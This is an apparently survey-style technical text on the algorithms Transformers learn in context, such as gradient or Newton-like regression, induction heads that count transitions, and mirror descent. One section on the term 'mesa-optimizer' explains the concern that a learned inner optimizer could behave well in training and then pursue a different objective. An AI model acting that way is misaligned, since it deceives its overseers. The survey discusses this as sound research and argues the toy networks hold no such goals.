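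Each layer from about the third to the ninth corresponded to roughly three more Newton iterations. The equivalent number of gradient steps grew exponentially, with some single layers equivalent to hundreds of steps. The last layers essentially computed ordinary least squares.

Fu and colleagues also generated inputs with a condition number of 100. The directions in which the inputs were stretched changed from prompt to prompt, so no fixed rescaling stored in the weights could have helped. The Transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on well-conditioned inputs. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, which a 12-layer network could hardly carry out.

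This is good evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because Fu and colleagues found a similar trend with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature. They claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They proved that a Transformer can run k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers. That construction allows only four iterations in 12 layers, so the trained network, which matched about 21, must do something more compact. The readouts are a kind of probe, so they don't show that the next layer starts from the prediction they extract.

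The result also fits poorly with Proposition 2. Each step of the proposition's iteration multiplies by the matrix of past inputs once more, as in conjugate gradients, and Fu and colleagues found that conjugate gradients converged more slowly than the Transformer. Newton's method roughly doubles the highest power of that matrix with every iteration. However, the two studies used different tasks, and von Oswald and colleagues' comparisons covered at most seven layers.

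Later work suggests that part of the disagreement is about names. Lutz and colleagues trained linear attention networks to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They removed heads, rounded the weights and dropped the smallest ones until a simple rule remained. Applying this rule layer by layer reproduced the network's activations with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

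In Lutz and colleagues' account, each layer shrinks the stored inputs most in the directions where they are largest, which improves the conditioning for later layers. It also corrects the prediction in a way that resembles a gradient step. Because each layer rewrites the stored inputs, the powers of the data matrix can grow much faster than one per layer. Lutz and colleagues proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate. They also report that earlier work had found the same update in a simpler setting and interpreted it as preconditioned gradient descent.

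So one set of weights can fit both descriptions. The measurable differences are how fast the error falls from layer to layer and how much that rate depends on the condition number. Plain gradient descent matches deep networks poorly in both respects. Evidence from weights is stronger than evidence from outputs, but these networks had no softmax or MLPs. Their mask also let all the examples exchange information, so they did not face the causal problem that Proposition 2 was designed to solve.

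### A formula instead of iterations

A network could also compute the least-squares answer more directly. In the simplest regression, with one input, a slope and an intercept, the formula for the slope is a ratio of two sums. Only the division is difficult for attention. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) notes that gradient descent performs this division implicitly, by repeated multiplication and addition. The paper reports that a small linear-attention network, trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, mainly uses an approximation to the formula rather than gradient descent.

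In a related experiment with masked attention, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) compares a trained network with gradient descent. The network's average squared error was 0.000058, comparable to that of four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size. A network that small appears unable to run four steps using the known construction. This is evidence against the network using that construction, though a different set of weights might compress the four steps, much as Fu and colleagues' network seems to have compressed the steps of Newton's method.

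*Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of the context on a Transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of the block's MLP. This equivalence holds whether or not the network fits a predictor to the examples, so it can't show that the network does. The paper connects the weight changes to gradient descent on a least-squares error only for linear attention with suitable weights, and calls the general case analytically intractable.

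Even linear attention may optimise more than one objective. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) analyses multi-layer linear-attention networks on sequences in which each state depends on the last. For one family of weights, the forward pass is equivalent to preconditioned gradient descent on two groups of objectives at once, and the squared prediction error is only part of them.

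### Averaging instead of fitting

All the methods so far fit a rule, whereas an induction head finds past inputs similar to the current one and averages what followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. On 8, 4, 2 the available targets are 4 and 2, so the average lies between 2 and 4 and cannot reach 1.

On many sequences the averages would do better than this, because a long context may contain a state close to the current one. That becomes less likely as the dimension grows. Ten evenly spaced points can cover a line without large gaps, but covering a cube equally well takes a thousand, and each further dimension multiplies the number by ten. A linear rule needs far fewer examples, because its number of coefficients per output grows only in proportion to the dimension.

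von Oswald and colleagues ran both methods on fully visible linear systems, keeping the ratio of context length to dimension fixed and tuning the sharpness of the averaging for each dimension. The error of least squares changed little as the dimension grew. The error of similarity-weighted averaging rose.

That comparison involves no Transformer, so it shows which method a network should use but not which one it has learned. The evidence about trained networks comes from the experiments that replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which can't reproduce the sharp softmax that close matching requires. In high dimensions, the replacements worked well after the first layer, which is evidence against averaging in those layers. They worked less well in low dimensions, so matching by similarity may play some part in those networks.

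### Does training lead to gradient descent?

Propositions 1 and 2 state that suitable weights exist. Many theoretical papers have results of this kind, but according to *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), very few prove that training reaches such weights. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that it does for one layer of linear attention with ready-made pairs, in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*.

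Training converges exactly to the structure of Proposition 1, which performs one gradient step from Φ₀ = 0, under assumptions about the data and the initial weights. The sequences follow x(t+1) = W x(t) without noise. W is diagonal, and its entries are complex numbers of absolute value one, so it rotates each coordinate without changing its magnitude. The first state must also satisfy a condition, which holds, for example, when its coordinates are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and finite moments. The relevant weight blocks start as multiples of the identity matrix.

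This does not make the trained network a good predictor. After a long context, the one-step prediction for each coordinate is approximately

a · x² · (true next value)

where x² is the squared magnitude of that coordinate and a is a constant that comes from the weights. A correct prediction needs a = 1/x², but x² varies between sequences and a cannot. Minimising the average squared error gives a = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶], where E denotes the average over sequences. For Gaussian starting states with variance σ² this equals 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). Since the average of x² is σ², the predictions are on average one fifth of the true values, however long the context.

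Zheng and colleagues confirmed the factor of one fifth in simulations. They also found starting states for which one step is enough. If each sequence begins with a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size c, then x² is always c² at that coordinate, so the network learns a = 1/c² and predicts correctly.

For data that does not meet the condition, they analysed sequences that all start from the same state, a vector of ones. They proved that training on these sequences does not produce plain gradient descent on the least-squares error unless the off-diagonal entries of the relevant weight blocks are held fixed. In simulations, the blocks had large diagonal entries and nonzero off-diagonal entries, which looks like a preconditioned gradient step. When the data met the condition but the weights started from random Gaussian values, the trained blocks still had a diagonal pattern, but the diagonal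 values differed between coordinates, as if each coordinate had its own step size.

The starting guess matters too. If the multipliers in the training data average 0.5, a sensible guess for what follows 2, before any examples, is 1. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined regression problems whose true coefficients have a non-zero average. On these problems, linear attention is no longer equivalent to one gradient step, and adding heads does not remove the remaining error, which they trace to the initial guess for the query's answer.

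*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends one-step results to classification. But its single-layer network learned from a gradient-descent teacher, so the training signal already contained the algorithm. It is still unclear when training deeper networks only on prediction errors produces a circuit that fits a predictor to the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical survey of deep learning, lists this as an open problem.

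### Outside the training range

If a network runs least squares, it should keep working when the targets get larger. Multiplying every target by ten while keeping the inputs fixed makes the least-squares prediction ten times larger. The same holds for gradient descent that starts from zero with a fixed step size, because its prediction is also linear in the targets. In both cases, the error relative to the targets should stay the same.

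Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested this by training 12-layer softmax Transformers on polynomials with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then widening only the coefficient range. For straight lines, the mean squared error was 0.000009 in the training range, 0.04 when the coefficient range doubled, and 27 when it was ten times as wide. Least squares was exact in all three cases, and always answering zero would give an error of about 44 in the last.

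The normalisation before the final readout is part of the cause, because it limits how large a prediction can be. But networks trained without it also failed. Naim and colleagues attribute the rest to attention that concentrates on a few examples when the numbers fall outside the familiar range. That would make sense if softmax layers approximate linear attention only when their scores are small, since larger numbers can produce larger scores.

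The experiment rules out the claim that these networks execute least squares in general. They may still approximate a least-squares fit over the range of numbers they were trained on. The result also doesn't apply to the linear-attention networks, which have no softmax and no final normalisation of this kind.

A rescaling test needs careful design to count as evidence against gradient descent, because even a network that implements Proposition 1 perfectly can fail it. For example, doubling every number in 8, 4, 2 gives 16, 8, 4, where the correct answer is 2. One gradient step with the same step size of 0.01 predicts 0.01 · (16·8 + 8·4) · 4 = 6.4, because each term in the prediction multiplies three inputs, and all three have doubled.

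### Why "mesa-optimizer"?

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned fitting procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper on the risks of learned optimization. Training is an optimization process, and the trained network may also run one of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called the outer process the base optimizer, the inner one the mesa-optimizer, and the inner one's objective the mesa-objective. Their main concern was a capable system whose mesa-objective differs from the objective it was trained on, so that it behaves well in training and pursues something else afterwards.

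In the sequence models, the mesa-objective is the squared error on past pairs, and the matrix being optimized predicts the next observation. The network does not choose actions or make plans, and its fit lasts only as long as the sequence. A fitted predictor is not a goal, so finding a fitting stage is not evidence that a network has acquired goals of its own.

It is also debatable whether the one-layer case meets the original definition of mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues meant a system that searches among possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The head in Proposition 1 computes 16, 8 and 0.8, but it never compares candidate multipliers or computes the squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless present their networks as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs", and add that the phenomenon needs more study outside their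 controlled setting.

The networks show a harmless version of the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Fitting every neighbouring pair reduces the training loss on continuous sequences, but on prompts made of separate worked examples it included false pairs in the fit. The networks' predictions still improved as examples accumulated, but were less accurate than a fit to the correct pairs alone would have been.

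## How do Transformers predict symbols by counting past transitions?

In the sequence A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed A once. If the sequence comes from a Markov chain, these transitions are the evidence for what follows the final A, and they give B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3. A network that used only the frequencies of single symbols would give A 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7, so it would predict A, even though A has never followed A in the sequence.

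A two-layer Transformer can count the transitions with a statistical induction head. The first layer copies each symbol one place to the right, so every position also stores its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |

At position 7, the second-layer head compares the current symbol, A, with the predecessor stored at each position. It finds matches at positions 2, 4 and 6, divides its attention equally among them, and averages the symbols there, which are B, C and B. If each symbol is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own slot and 0 elsewhere, the average is (0, 2/3, 1/3). The softmax produces these ratios directly, so the circuit doesn't need to store the counts 2 and 3.

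Averaging past targets and fitting a linear rule give the same answer on one-hot symbols, though they give different answers on numerical sequences. For the three pairs that start with A, the squared inputs sum to 3 and the products of input and target sum to 2 for B and 1 for C, so least squares also gives 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Pairs that start with B or C don't affect this, because their input vectors are orthogonal to A's. Softmax attention divides by 3 when it normalizes its weights, whereas linear attention needs several layers to approximate that division.

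### Two parameters

Gibson and colleagues reduced this circuit to two numbers. The previous-state strength δ controls how strongly the first layer prefers the position just before, and the matching strength β controls how strongly the second layer prefers positions whose stored predecessor is the current symbol. Let A₁(j, k) be the first-layer attention from position j to position k, and A₂(i, j) the second-layer attention from i to j. Then

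log A₁(j, k) = δ · [k = j − 1] − log Z₁

log A₂(i, j) = β · Σ A₁(j, k) · [s(k) = s(i)] − log Z₂

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over positions k before j, and Z₁ and Z₂ make the weights add up to one.

When δ is very large, each position stores exactly its predecessor. In the example, the sum is then 1 at positions 2, 4 and 6 and 0 at the other four. Position 1 never matches, because nothing comes before it. With β = 2, each match gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 before normalisation and each other position gets a weight of 1, for a total of about 26.17. The prediction for B is 2 × 7.39 / 26.17 ≈ 0.56. C gets 0.28, and A gets 0.15, because all four positions that don't match hold an A.

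| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| very large | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At β = 0, the second layer spreads its attention evenly and the circuit returns the symbol frequencies. Increasing β moves the prediction from these frequencies to transition counts. How large β must be depends on the alphabet. With ten equally common symbols, only about one position in ten matches, so β = 2 would leave 55% of the attention on the wrong positions, however long the sequence.

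A little leakage can help in short sequences. With all transition tables equally likely, the add-one estimate given earlier is 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. The prediction at β = 2 is closer to this than the raw frequencies are. Raw frequencies also give A a probability of zero, so the cross-entropy loss would be infinite if A came next. The resemblance to the add-one estimate is limited to short sequences because adding one matters less as the counts grow, while the leakage from a fixed β doesn't fade.

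Gibson and colleagues identified the two main parameters by training a larger model, a simplified attention-only network. Because it treats all symbols alike, the network has only eight parameters plus the preferences for relative positions. When they trained it, the first layer's preference for the previous position and one of the second layer's matching parameters dominated. The first layer's content matching, the second layer's positional preferences and its other three matching parameters stayed at zero.

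The circuit in the full network, which has MLPs, is more complicated. Gibson and colleagues traced it by ablating one connection at a time and found that the second attention layer gets its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP, whereas an induction head doesn't need an MLP. They consider the essential computation to be the same, but the formula is a simplified model of the circuit.

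### From copying to counting

The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which works well when a passage repeats. In a Markov chain, earlier occurrences of a symbol can have different successors, so copying one successor gives a noisy prediction. Attending equally to all the successors gives the transition frequencies.

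Edelman and colleagues trained Transformers on sequences best predicted by counting past transitions, and in 2024 they named the resulting circuit a statistical induction head. It has the same wiring as the induction head that copies. They also found evidence that the simpler solution, counting single symbols, may delay the formation of the circuit that counts pairs.

They also extended the task to longer patterns. The last two symbols of A B A C A B A are B A, and the only earlier B A comes before a C. A network that matched the last two symbols would predict C, while one that matched only the last symbol would favour B. The longer match is right if the next symbol depends on the last two, but if it depends only on the last one, the longer match discards two of the three relevant observations.

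*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) describes these heads as performing close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. It also criticises the 2024 study for assuming unlimited training data and for not exploring how robust the network is to changes in the prior, the distribution from which the chains are drawn. Edelman and colleagues did vary the prior, but to see how learning changed.

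### How training finds the circuit

Before the circuit forms, δ and β are both near zero, and the network predicts from single-symbol frequencies. Neither parameter helps much alone, because the second layer has to use the stored predecessors, and it can't match on them usefully if each position stores an even blend of everything so far. A rough calculation therefore suggests that the loss depends on the product βδ. That product is also positive when both parameters are negative, so it doesn't explain why training reliably makes them positive.

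Gibson and colleagues traced the direction to two small statistical biases. The one that raises δ is that, averaged over random chains, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to match the symbol before the current one. With their ten symbols, the average probability of returning to a symbol after two steps is about 10.8% instead of 10%, because some symbols tend to repeat themselves. The model can therefore reduce its loss a little by attending to the previous position and predicting the symbol there. The finished circuit needs the same attention pattern, although it doesn't make this prediction.

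The bias that raises β exists even while the first layer averages evenly. If B often follows A, the averages stored at positions of B contain slightly more A than usual. The excess at position j is about 1/j, but its sum over a sequence of length N is proportional to log N, so matching strengthens faster at first. Once both parameters are around 1, the exponential in the softmax amplifies their effect and the loss drops abruptly.

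To test this account, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last symbol of each training sequence with a resampled one, which removes the bias on δ but leaves most of the sequence's statistics intact. In theory, δ should then grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, because only β increases it, and this happened in the simplified network. The theory also predicts that the time before the drop grows as N / log N when the network learns only from its prediction at the end of each sequence. This held in the simplified network and in a two-layer Transformer without its first MLP. More sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory doesn't capture.

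Changing the training data changed how the circuit formed. This is causal evidence about training, but it doesn't establish what information a given vector encodes in the finished network.

### Working out which past symbol matters

In a Markov chain, each symbol depends on the one just before it. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied sequences in which each symbol depends on the one k places back, with a lag k that varies between sequences. All the sequences share the same transition table, so the network can store the table in its weights, but it has to infer the lag from the context.

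Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, each followed by the other with probability 0.9 and by itself with probability 0.1. The lag is either 1 or 2, and the sequence so far is A A B B A A B. If the lag is 1, the next symbol depends on the final B and is probably A. If the lag is 2, it depends on the A just before that B and is probably B.

In the three-layer construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, the first layer measures how well each lag explains each symbol. For example, the B at position 4 has a B just before it and an A two places back. The stored table gives this B a probability of 0.1 under lag 1 and 0.9 under lag 2, so the lags get shares of 0.1 and 0.9. At position 3, both lags point to an A, so each gets a share of 0.5. Attention can compute these shares if its scores are the logarithms of the transition probabilities, because the exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm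 and the normalisation turns the probabilities into shares.

The second layer averages the shares over the sequence. For lag 2, the shares at positions 3 to 7 are 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.66. The average for lag 1 is therefore 0.34. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant, 100 in the experiments, and applies another softmax. Almost all its attention then goes to position 6, two places before the next symbol. It copies the A from there, and the output layer looks up A in the stored table and predicts B with probability 0.9.

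Two layers are not enough for this algorithm because the head that copies a symbol needs the inferred lag to attend to the right place. That head must therefore come after the layer that averages the evidence. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer networks with four combinations of heads, and all failed. Adding layers beyond the third brought no improvement.

A network could in principle treat the task as counting longer patterns. With five symbols and lags of up to three, it would have to estimate 625 frequencies from a sequence of 128 symbols. Inferring the lag requires far less data because the transition table is already in the weights.

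The construction only approximates Bayesian inference. It adds up shares, whereas an exact calculation would multiply the probabilities at successive positions, which in the example favours lag 2 by 81 to 1. In a long sequence, the construction picks the correct lag only if that lag has the largest share on average. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that no wrong lag has a larger average share when there are two lags, and in some other special cases, and they checked the general case by simulation.

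### How closely the trained networks match

D'Angelo and colleagues trained both standard and "disentangled" Transformers. The disentangled ones have no MLPs and concatenate the outputs of their layers instead of adding them, so researchers can see what each layer produced. Both kinds predicted as well as the construction, which did as well as choosing the most likely lag. The attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to the constructed ones, and the first-layer attention followed the logarithm of the true transition table.

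Trained networks match the construction less closely in the second layer. For three consecutive lags, the construction uses three heads, each reading every third position, because the shares from neighbouring positions would otherwise overwrite one another. Trained networks had a similar diagonal pattern but a somewhat different structure. When D'Angelo and colleagues allowed only one head, the trained networks did better than the one-head construction, but the researchers could not interpret how they combined the evidence. Standard networks with 64-dimensional vectors also performed well on sequences of 128 symbols, although the construction gives every position its own dimension. The evidence therefore supports the roles of the first and third layers better than any particular account of the second.

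### One step of mirror descent

The sequences above use a single lag. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, let the lag vary within a sequence. Each symbol depends on one of the last m symbols, and the lag is drawn at random with probabilities λ(1) to λ(m). These probabilities are fixed within a sequence but differ between sequences, and the network has to estimate them.

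One approach starts with equal probabilities and moves them in the direction that makes the observed sequence more likely. For A A B B A A B with two lags, the starting probabilities are (½, ½) and the gradient of the log-likelihood is (3.4, 6.6), which is twice the sum of the shares for each lag. An ordinary gradient step of size 1/3 would give 1.63 and 2.70, which are not probabilities.

Mirror descent is a version of gradient descent that measures distance in a way suited to the set of permitted values. For probabilities, the usual choice leads to a multiplicative update. Each probability is multiplied by the exponential of the step size η times its gradient, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one:

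new λ(g) = λ(g) · exp(η · gradient(g)) / total

With η = 1/3, this gives weights of 0.256 for lag 1 and 0.744 for lag 2. The prediction for B is then 0.256 × 0.1 + 0.744 × 0.9, or about 0.70.

When the starting probabilities are equal, this update is exactly a softmax, so attention can compute it. The three-layer construction of D'Angelo and Flammarion closely resembles the selective induction head. The first layer computes the shares, the second averages them, and the third applies a softmax to the averages and attends to the last m symbols with the resulting weights. Unlike in the selective induction head, the third layer keeps a mixture of lags instead of choosing one, and each lag has its own slot in the vector, so the second layer needs only one head.

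A single step of mirror descent works better here than running the algorithm to convergence. The Bayes-optimal estimate for lag 2 in the example, with all values of λ equally likely beforehand, is about 0.72, which gives B a probability of 0.68. Full convergence would reach the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is 1, and predict B with probability 0.9, but seven symbols are far too few to justify that. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that when the evidence is weak, one step of size 1/(m + 1) agrees with the Bayes-optimal estimate to first order. In longer sequences the one-step and Bayes-optimal estimates diverge, and a few more steps help, though full convergence still does worse.

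They trained three-layer networks, both standard and disentangled, on sequences with five symbols and three to five lags. The networks' error matched that of the construction and the one-step estimator across a wide range of lengths. On long sequences, all of them did worse than the Bayes-optimal predictor. This match is more informative than it would be if all of them had performed optimally, since many good methods would converge on the optimum. The attention maps also agreed, and the disentangled networks' first-layer weights, after a softmax, resembled the true transition table.

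Five-layer networks performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, and occasionally better. D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of performance, and they have no construction for several steps.

Some features of the experiment make agreement with the construction more likely. The networks had no MLPs. They were trained on squared error because a softmax on the output would have distorted the construction's probabilities. They were also trained only on the prediction at the end of each sequence. The construction stores a single step size, which can't suit every position, so training on all positions would have forced a compromise. Training with MLPs and the usual loss might produce a different algorithm.

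The name "mirror descent" also depends heavily on the exponential in the third layer, which is the only thing that distinguishes the computation from expectation-maximisation, a different algorithm for the same problem. One step of expectation-maximisation from equal starting probabilities would return the same averages as the second layer, 0.34 and 0.66.

The evidence that trained networks match both the selective head and the mixture model comes from outputs, attention maps and weights. Patching would test this more directly. In the mixture example, swapping only the averages 0.34 and 0.66 at the last position should lower the predicted probability of B from about 0.70 to about 0.30.

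### Counting transitions in chaotic systems

Chaotic systems follow deterministic rules, but if we measure only one variable, and only roughly, the next value looks partly random. Bao and colleagues sorted such measurements into 100 bins and treated each bin as a symbol. Across 100 pairs of systems, after training on one system, their two-layer networks forecast the other better than simple baselines such as predicting the mean.

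Bao and colleagues propose that the network treats a window of the last few values as the system's state, a method called delay embedding, and counts which value followed each earlier occurrence of that window. This is the same as matching B A instead of A in the earlier example. The resulting table of transitions between windows approximates the system's transfer operator, which takes a probability distribution over states and returns the distribution one step later.

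Part of the evidence is the Lorenz-96 result described earlier, in which the effective Markov order rose with the attractor's dimension. A fixed window would not produce this rise, but the result doesn't show that the network counts what follows each window.

Bao and colleagues also compared eigenvalues obtained from the network's predictions with those calculated from the system's full state. The leading eigenvalues of a transition table describe a system's slowest changes. For example, if a system switches between two regions with probability 0.01 at each step, its table has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.98. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the long-run distribution, half in each region, and 0.98 means that any imbalance between the regions shrinks by 2% per step. To build a transition table for the network, Bao and colleagues grouped contexts that ended in the same short window and sampled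 the network's predictions for each group. The table's leading eigenvalues closely matched those of the system.

This shows that the predictions reproduce the system's slow behaviour, which is impressive for a network trained on a different system. It is weaker evidence about how the network makes those predictions, because the procedure produces a transition table from any forecaster. For example, a network could find one earlier occurrence of the window and copy the value that followed. Averaged over many contexts, the copied values would occur with roughly the same frequencies as the true transitions, so the table would look much as it would if the network had counted.

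The third result concerns context length. If a state has M possible successors and has occurred N times, the expected error of a table built by counting, measured as KL divergence, is about

(M − 1) / (2N)

With three successors, the error is 0.01 after 100 occurrences and 0.005 after 200. The number of occurrences grows in proportion to the context length C, so the error should fall as 1/C. Bao and colleagues found this scaling for the network's long-run distribution across 500 pairs of systems. But 1/C is also the usual rate for any well-behaved method that estimates a fixed number of parameters, so the scaling alone doesn't show that the network is counting.

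When the researchers retrained the networks with different context lengths, the prediction loss on new systems stopped improving beyond a short context. They suggest that the network needs only short patterns to estimate the transfer operator. Another possible reason is that the loss includes the system's own unpredictability, which would hide small improvements.

Another of their results fits less well with pure counting. The loss on a new system increased with the statistical distance between that system and the training system, with a rank correlation of 0.72. If a network relied only on transitions in the context, its loss on the new system should not depend on which system it had trained on. Bao and colleagues explain the result with a formula that adds the new system's entropy to the divergence between the two systems' transition tables. That sum equals the loss of a predictor that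 ignores the context and uses the training system's table. The networks may well combine transitions in the context with what they learned about the training system.

The position encoding could also make it hard to count over a long context. According to the appendix on architecture, it reduces each attention score by the distance between the two positions. Taken literally, this means that a match 10 steps back gets about 22,000 times the weight of an equally good match 20 steps back, so the head would mostly copy from the latest match. To avoid this, the code would have to scale the penalty down, or the network would have to learn to compensate for it.

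The paper reports no ablation or patching experiments in its main text or appendices. Its only internal evidence comes from attention patterns, and the rest comes from the network's outputs. One could test the counting account without examining the network's internals, by changing the value that follows earlier occurrences of the current window in the context. A network that counts should shift its prediction in proportion to the number of occurrences edited, while one that copies the latest match should respond only to an edit of that match.

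## Does a model use one algorithm or several?

In many of the experiments described so far, every sequence had a new rule, so the network had to estimate it from the context. When the training sequences come from a limited set of rules, a network can instead store the rules in its weights and use the context only to work out which one applies. Gibson and colleagues found that changing the size of this set changed which algorithm a network learned. A network could also switch algorithms during training. Other experiments suggest that a trained network can use different mechanisms at neighbouring positions.

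### Four predictions from one sequence

Gibson and colleagues trained their two-layer networks on sequences of 256 symbols, each from one of K fixed, randomly drawn chains over ten symbols. The four ideal predictors are easier to compare with two symbols and two chains. Suppose that in one chain each symbol is followed by the other with probability 0.9, and that in the other chain each symbol is followed by itself with probability 0.9. Call them the alternating and the repeating chain. After A B A, the four predictors give B these probabilities:

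| Method | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Count single symbols | 0.40 |
| Count pairs | 0.67 |
| Identify the chain from single symbols | 0.50 |
| Identify the chain from pairs | 0.89 |

The two counting methods use the add-one estimate, which gives (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) from single symbols and (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) from pairs. The other two methods assume that the sequence comes from one of the known chains. Single symbols can't distinguish these chains, because both produce A and B equally often in the long run, so the third method averages 0.9 and 0.1. The fourth method uses pairs, which show that the sequence changes symbol twice. This has probability 0.81 under the alternating chain and 0.01 under the repeating one, so the alternating chain is 81 times as likely and the prediction is close to that chain's value of 0.9.

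Recognising a known chain takes much less data than estimating a new one. Gibson and colleagues tested predictors on 128 chains, each with ten possible symbols. The predictor that uses pairs to identify the chain approached its best performance after about 100 symbols, while the one that only counts pairs needed about 10,000 symbols to perform comparably.

But recognition can fail badly on an unfamiliar source. Suppose a fair coin generates the sequence of As and Bs. In about 100 flips, changes could easily outnumber repeats by ten. The odds in favour of the alternating chain would be 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, and the predictor would put the probability of a change at 0.9 when the correct value is 0.5. A longer sequence would not reliably correct this, whereas the estimate from counting pairs would approach 0.5.

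Gibson and colleagues call the two recognition strategies memorizing. The network memorizes the transition tables, so it can still predict a new sequence from a training chain.

### How a network recognises a chain

Both algorithms that use pairs begin with token binding, but they differ in the second attention layer. In a statistical induction head, this layer selects the pairs that begin with the current symbol, while in the memorizing circuit it spreads its attention over the whole sequence.

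Gibson and colleagues describe the rest of the memorizing circuit with two functions:

φ(n) = average of λ(s(i−1), s(i)) over positions i up to n

prediction = ψ(s(n), φ(n))

The first MLP computes λ, a code for each neighbouring pair. The second attention layer averages these codes into the task vector φ(n). The second MLP computes ψ, which maps the task vector and the current symbol s(n) to probabilities for the next symbol.

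The first MLP is necessary because attention alone could only add a code for the previous symbol to a code for the current one, and averaging these sums loses which symbols were paired. For example, A B A B and A A B B each contain three pairs of adjacent symbols. In both sequences, A comes first in two pairs and second in one, while B comes first in one and second in two. The averaged codes would therefore be identical, even though the first sequence alternates and the second mostly repeats. A nonlinear code for each pair can distinguish them. If λ is 1 when the two symbols differ and 0 when they match, its average is 1 for A B A B and 1/3 for A A B B.

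In the two-chain example, this single number would be enough to identify the chain in a long sequence. An average near 0.9 indicates the alternating chain, so the decoder should predict B after A and A after B. An average near 0.1 indicates the repeating chain, so the decoder should predict A after A and B after B. Replacing 0.9 with 0.1 while the current symbol is A should therefore change the prediction from B to A.

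Gibson and colleagues ran the equivalent test in the patching experiment described earlier, where they inserted task vectors from chain B while a network read sequences from chain A. They used a network trained on 128 chains and replaced the vector at every position. The patched network's predictions were close to those of an ideal predictor built to infer the chain from the B sequences but take the current symbol from the A sequences. The patch therefore made the network use B's transition table, but the network still looked up the row for the current symbol from A. The test also worked when they swapped the two sets of sequences.

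This is causal evidence for two parts of the stage claim: the task vector determines which table the network uses, and information about the current symbol arrives separately. A similar patch worked on networks that identified chains from single symbols, but in those networks the task vector was in the first attention layer's output. Anyone claiming that a network has a task vector therefore needs to specify where it is, because the location depends on the algorithm.

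Patching can't distinguish a vector that represents the probable chain from one that holds pair statistics. A decoding analysis addressed this by comparing the network's own vectors with artificial task vectors, some optimised to identify the chain and others to encode pair statistics. The chain could be decoded better from the network's vectors than from those optimised for statistics, as long as K was small enough for the width of the network. The network's vectors were never better for decoding the statistics than those optimised to identify the chain. This is good evidence that training favours a representation of the chain, though the advantage disappeared for the larger sets.

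The circuit's connections are less certain than the task vector. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuit in a network trained on 32 chains, where a small set of connections reproduced the behaviour. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the same set performed poorly, and adding connections helped only gradually. The patching result still held in these networks, so they seem to have the same general structure, with additional interactions that the simple diagram omits.

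### Why the number of chains matters

All the networks began by predicting from single-symbol frequencies. With few training chains, they then learned to identify the chain, first from single symbols and gradually from pairs. With more chains, they abruptly formed an induction head and counted pairs instead. Gibson and colleagues put the boundary at K ≈ 94 training chains, counting a network as having formed an induction head if its second layer's attention to the matching positions ever rose above 0.45.

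The boundary is sharp, but chance affects which side of it a network ends up on. The researchers trained 64 networks with K = 94 chains and different random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 updates, and few fell in between. Networks with the same architecture and number of chains can therefore learn different algorithms.

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary as a competition between circuits. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of two circuits' predictions:

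prediction = g · (induction circuit) + (1 − g) · (memorizing circuit)

If the induction circuit currently gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.3 and the memorizing circuit gives it 0.2, training increases g, the weight on the induction circuit. This also slows the memorizing circuit's learning, because its gradient is proportional to 1 − g. A small early lead can therefore grow, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better. Memorizing takes longer as the number of chains, K, increases, while the time at which the induction head forms hardly depends on K. The model therefore comes to rely on the induction head when K is large enough.

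A real network has no separate parameter for g, so the mixture is a simplification. But it implies that changing how fast either circuit learns should move the boundary. The researchers tested this in two ways.

They first slowed the learning of the induction head by reducing the gradient through the first layer's previous-position attention to a tenth of its normal size, without changing the network's forward pass. The threshold roughly doubled. The network could still represent exactly the same algorithms, so the change must have come from training.

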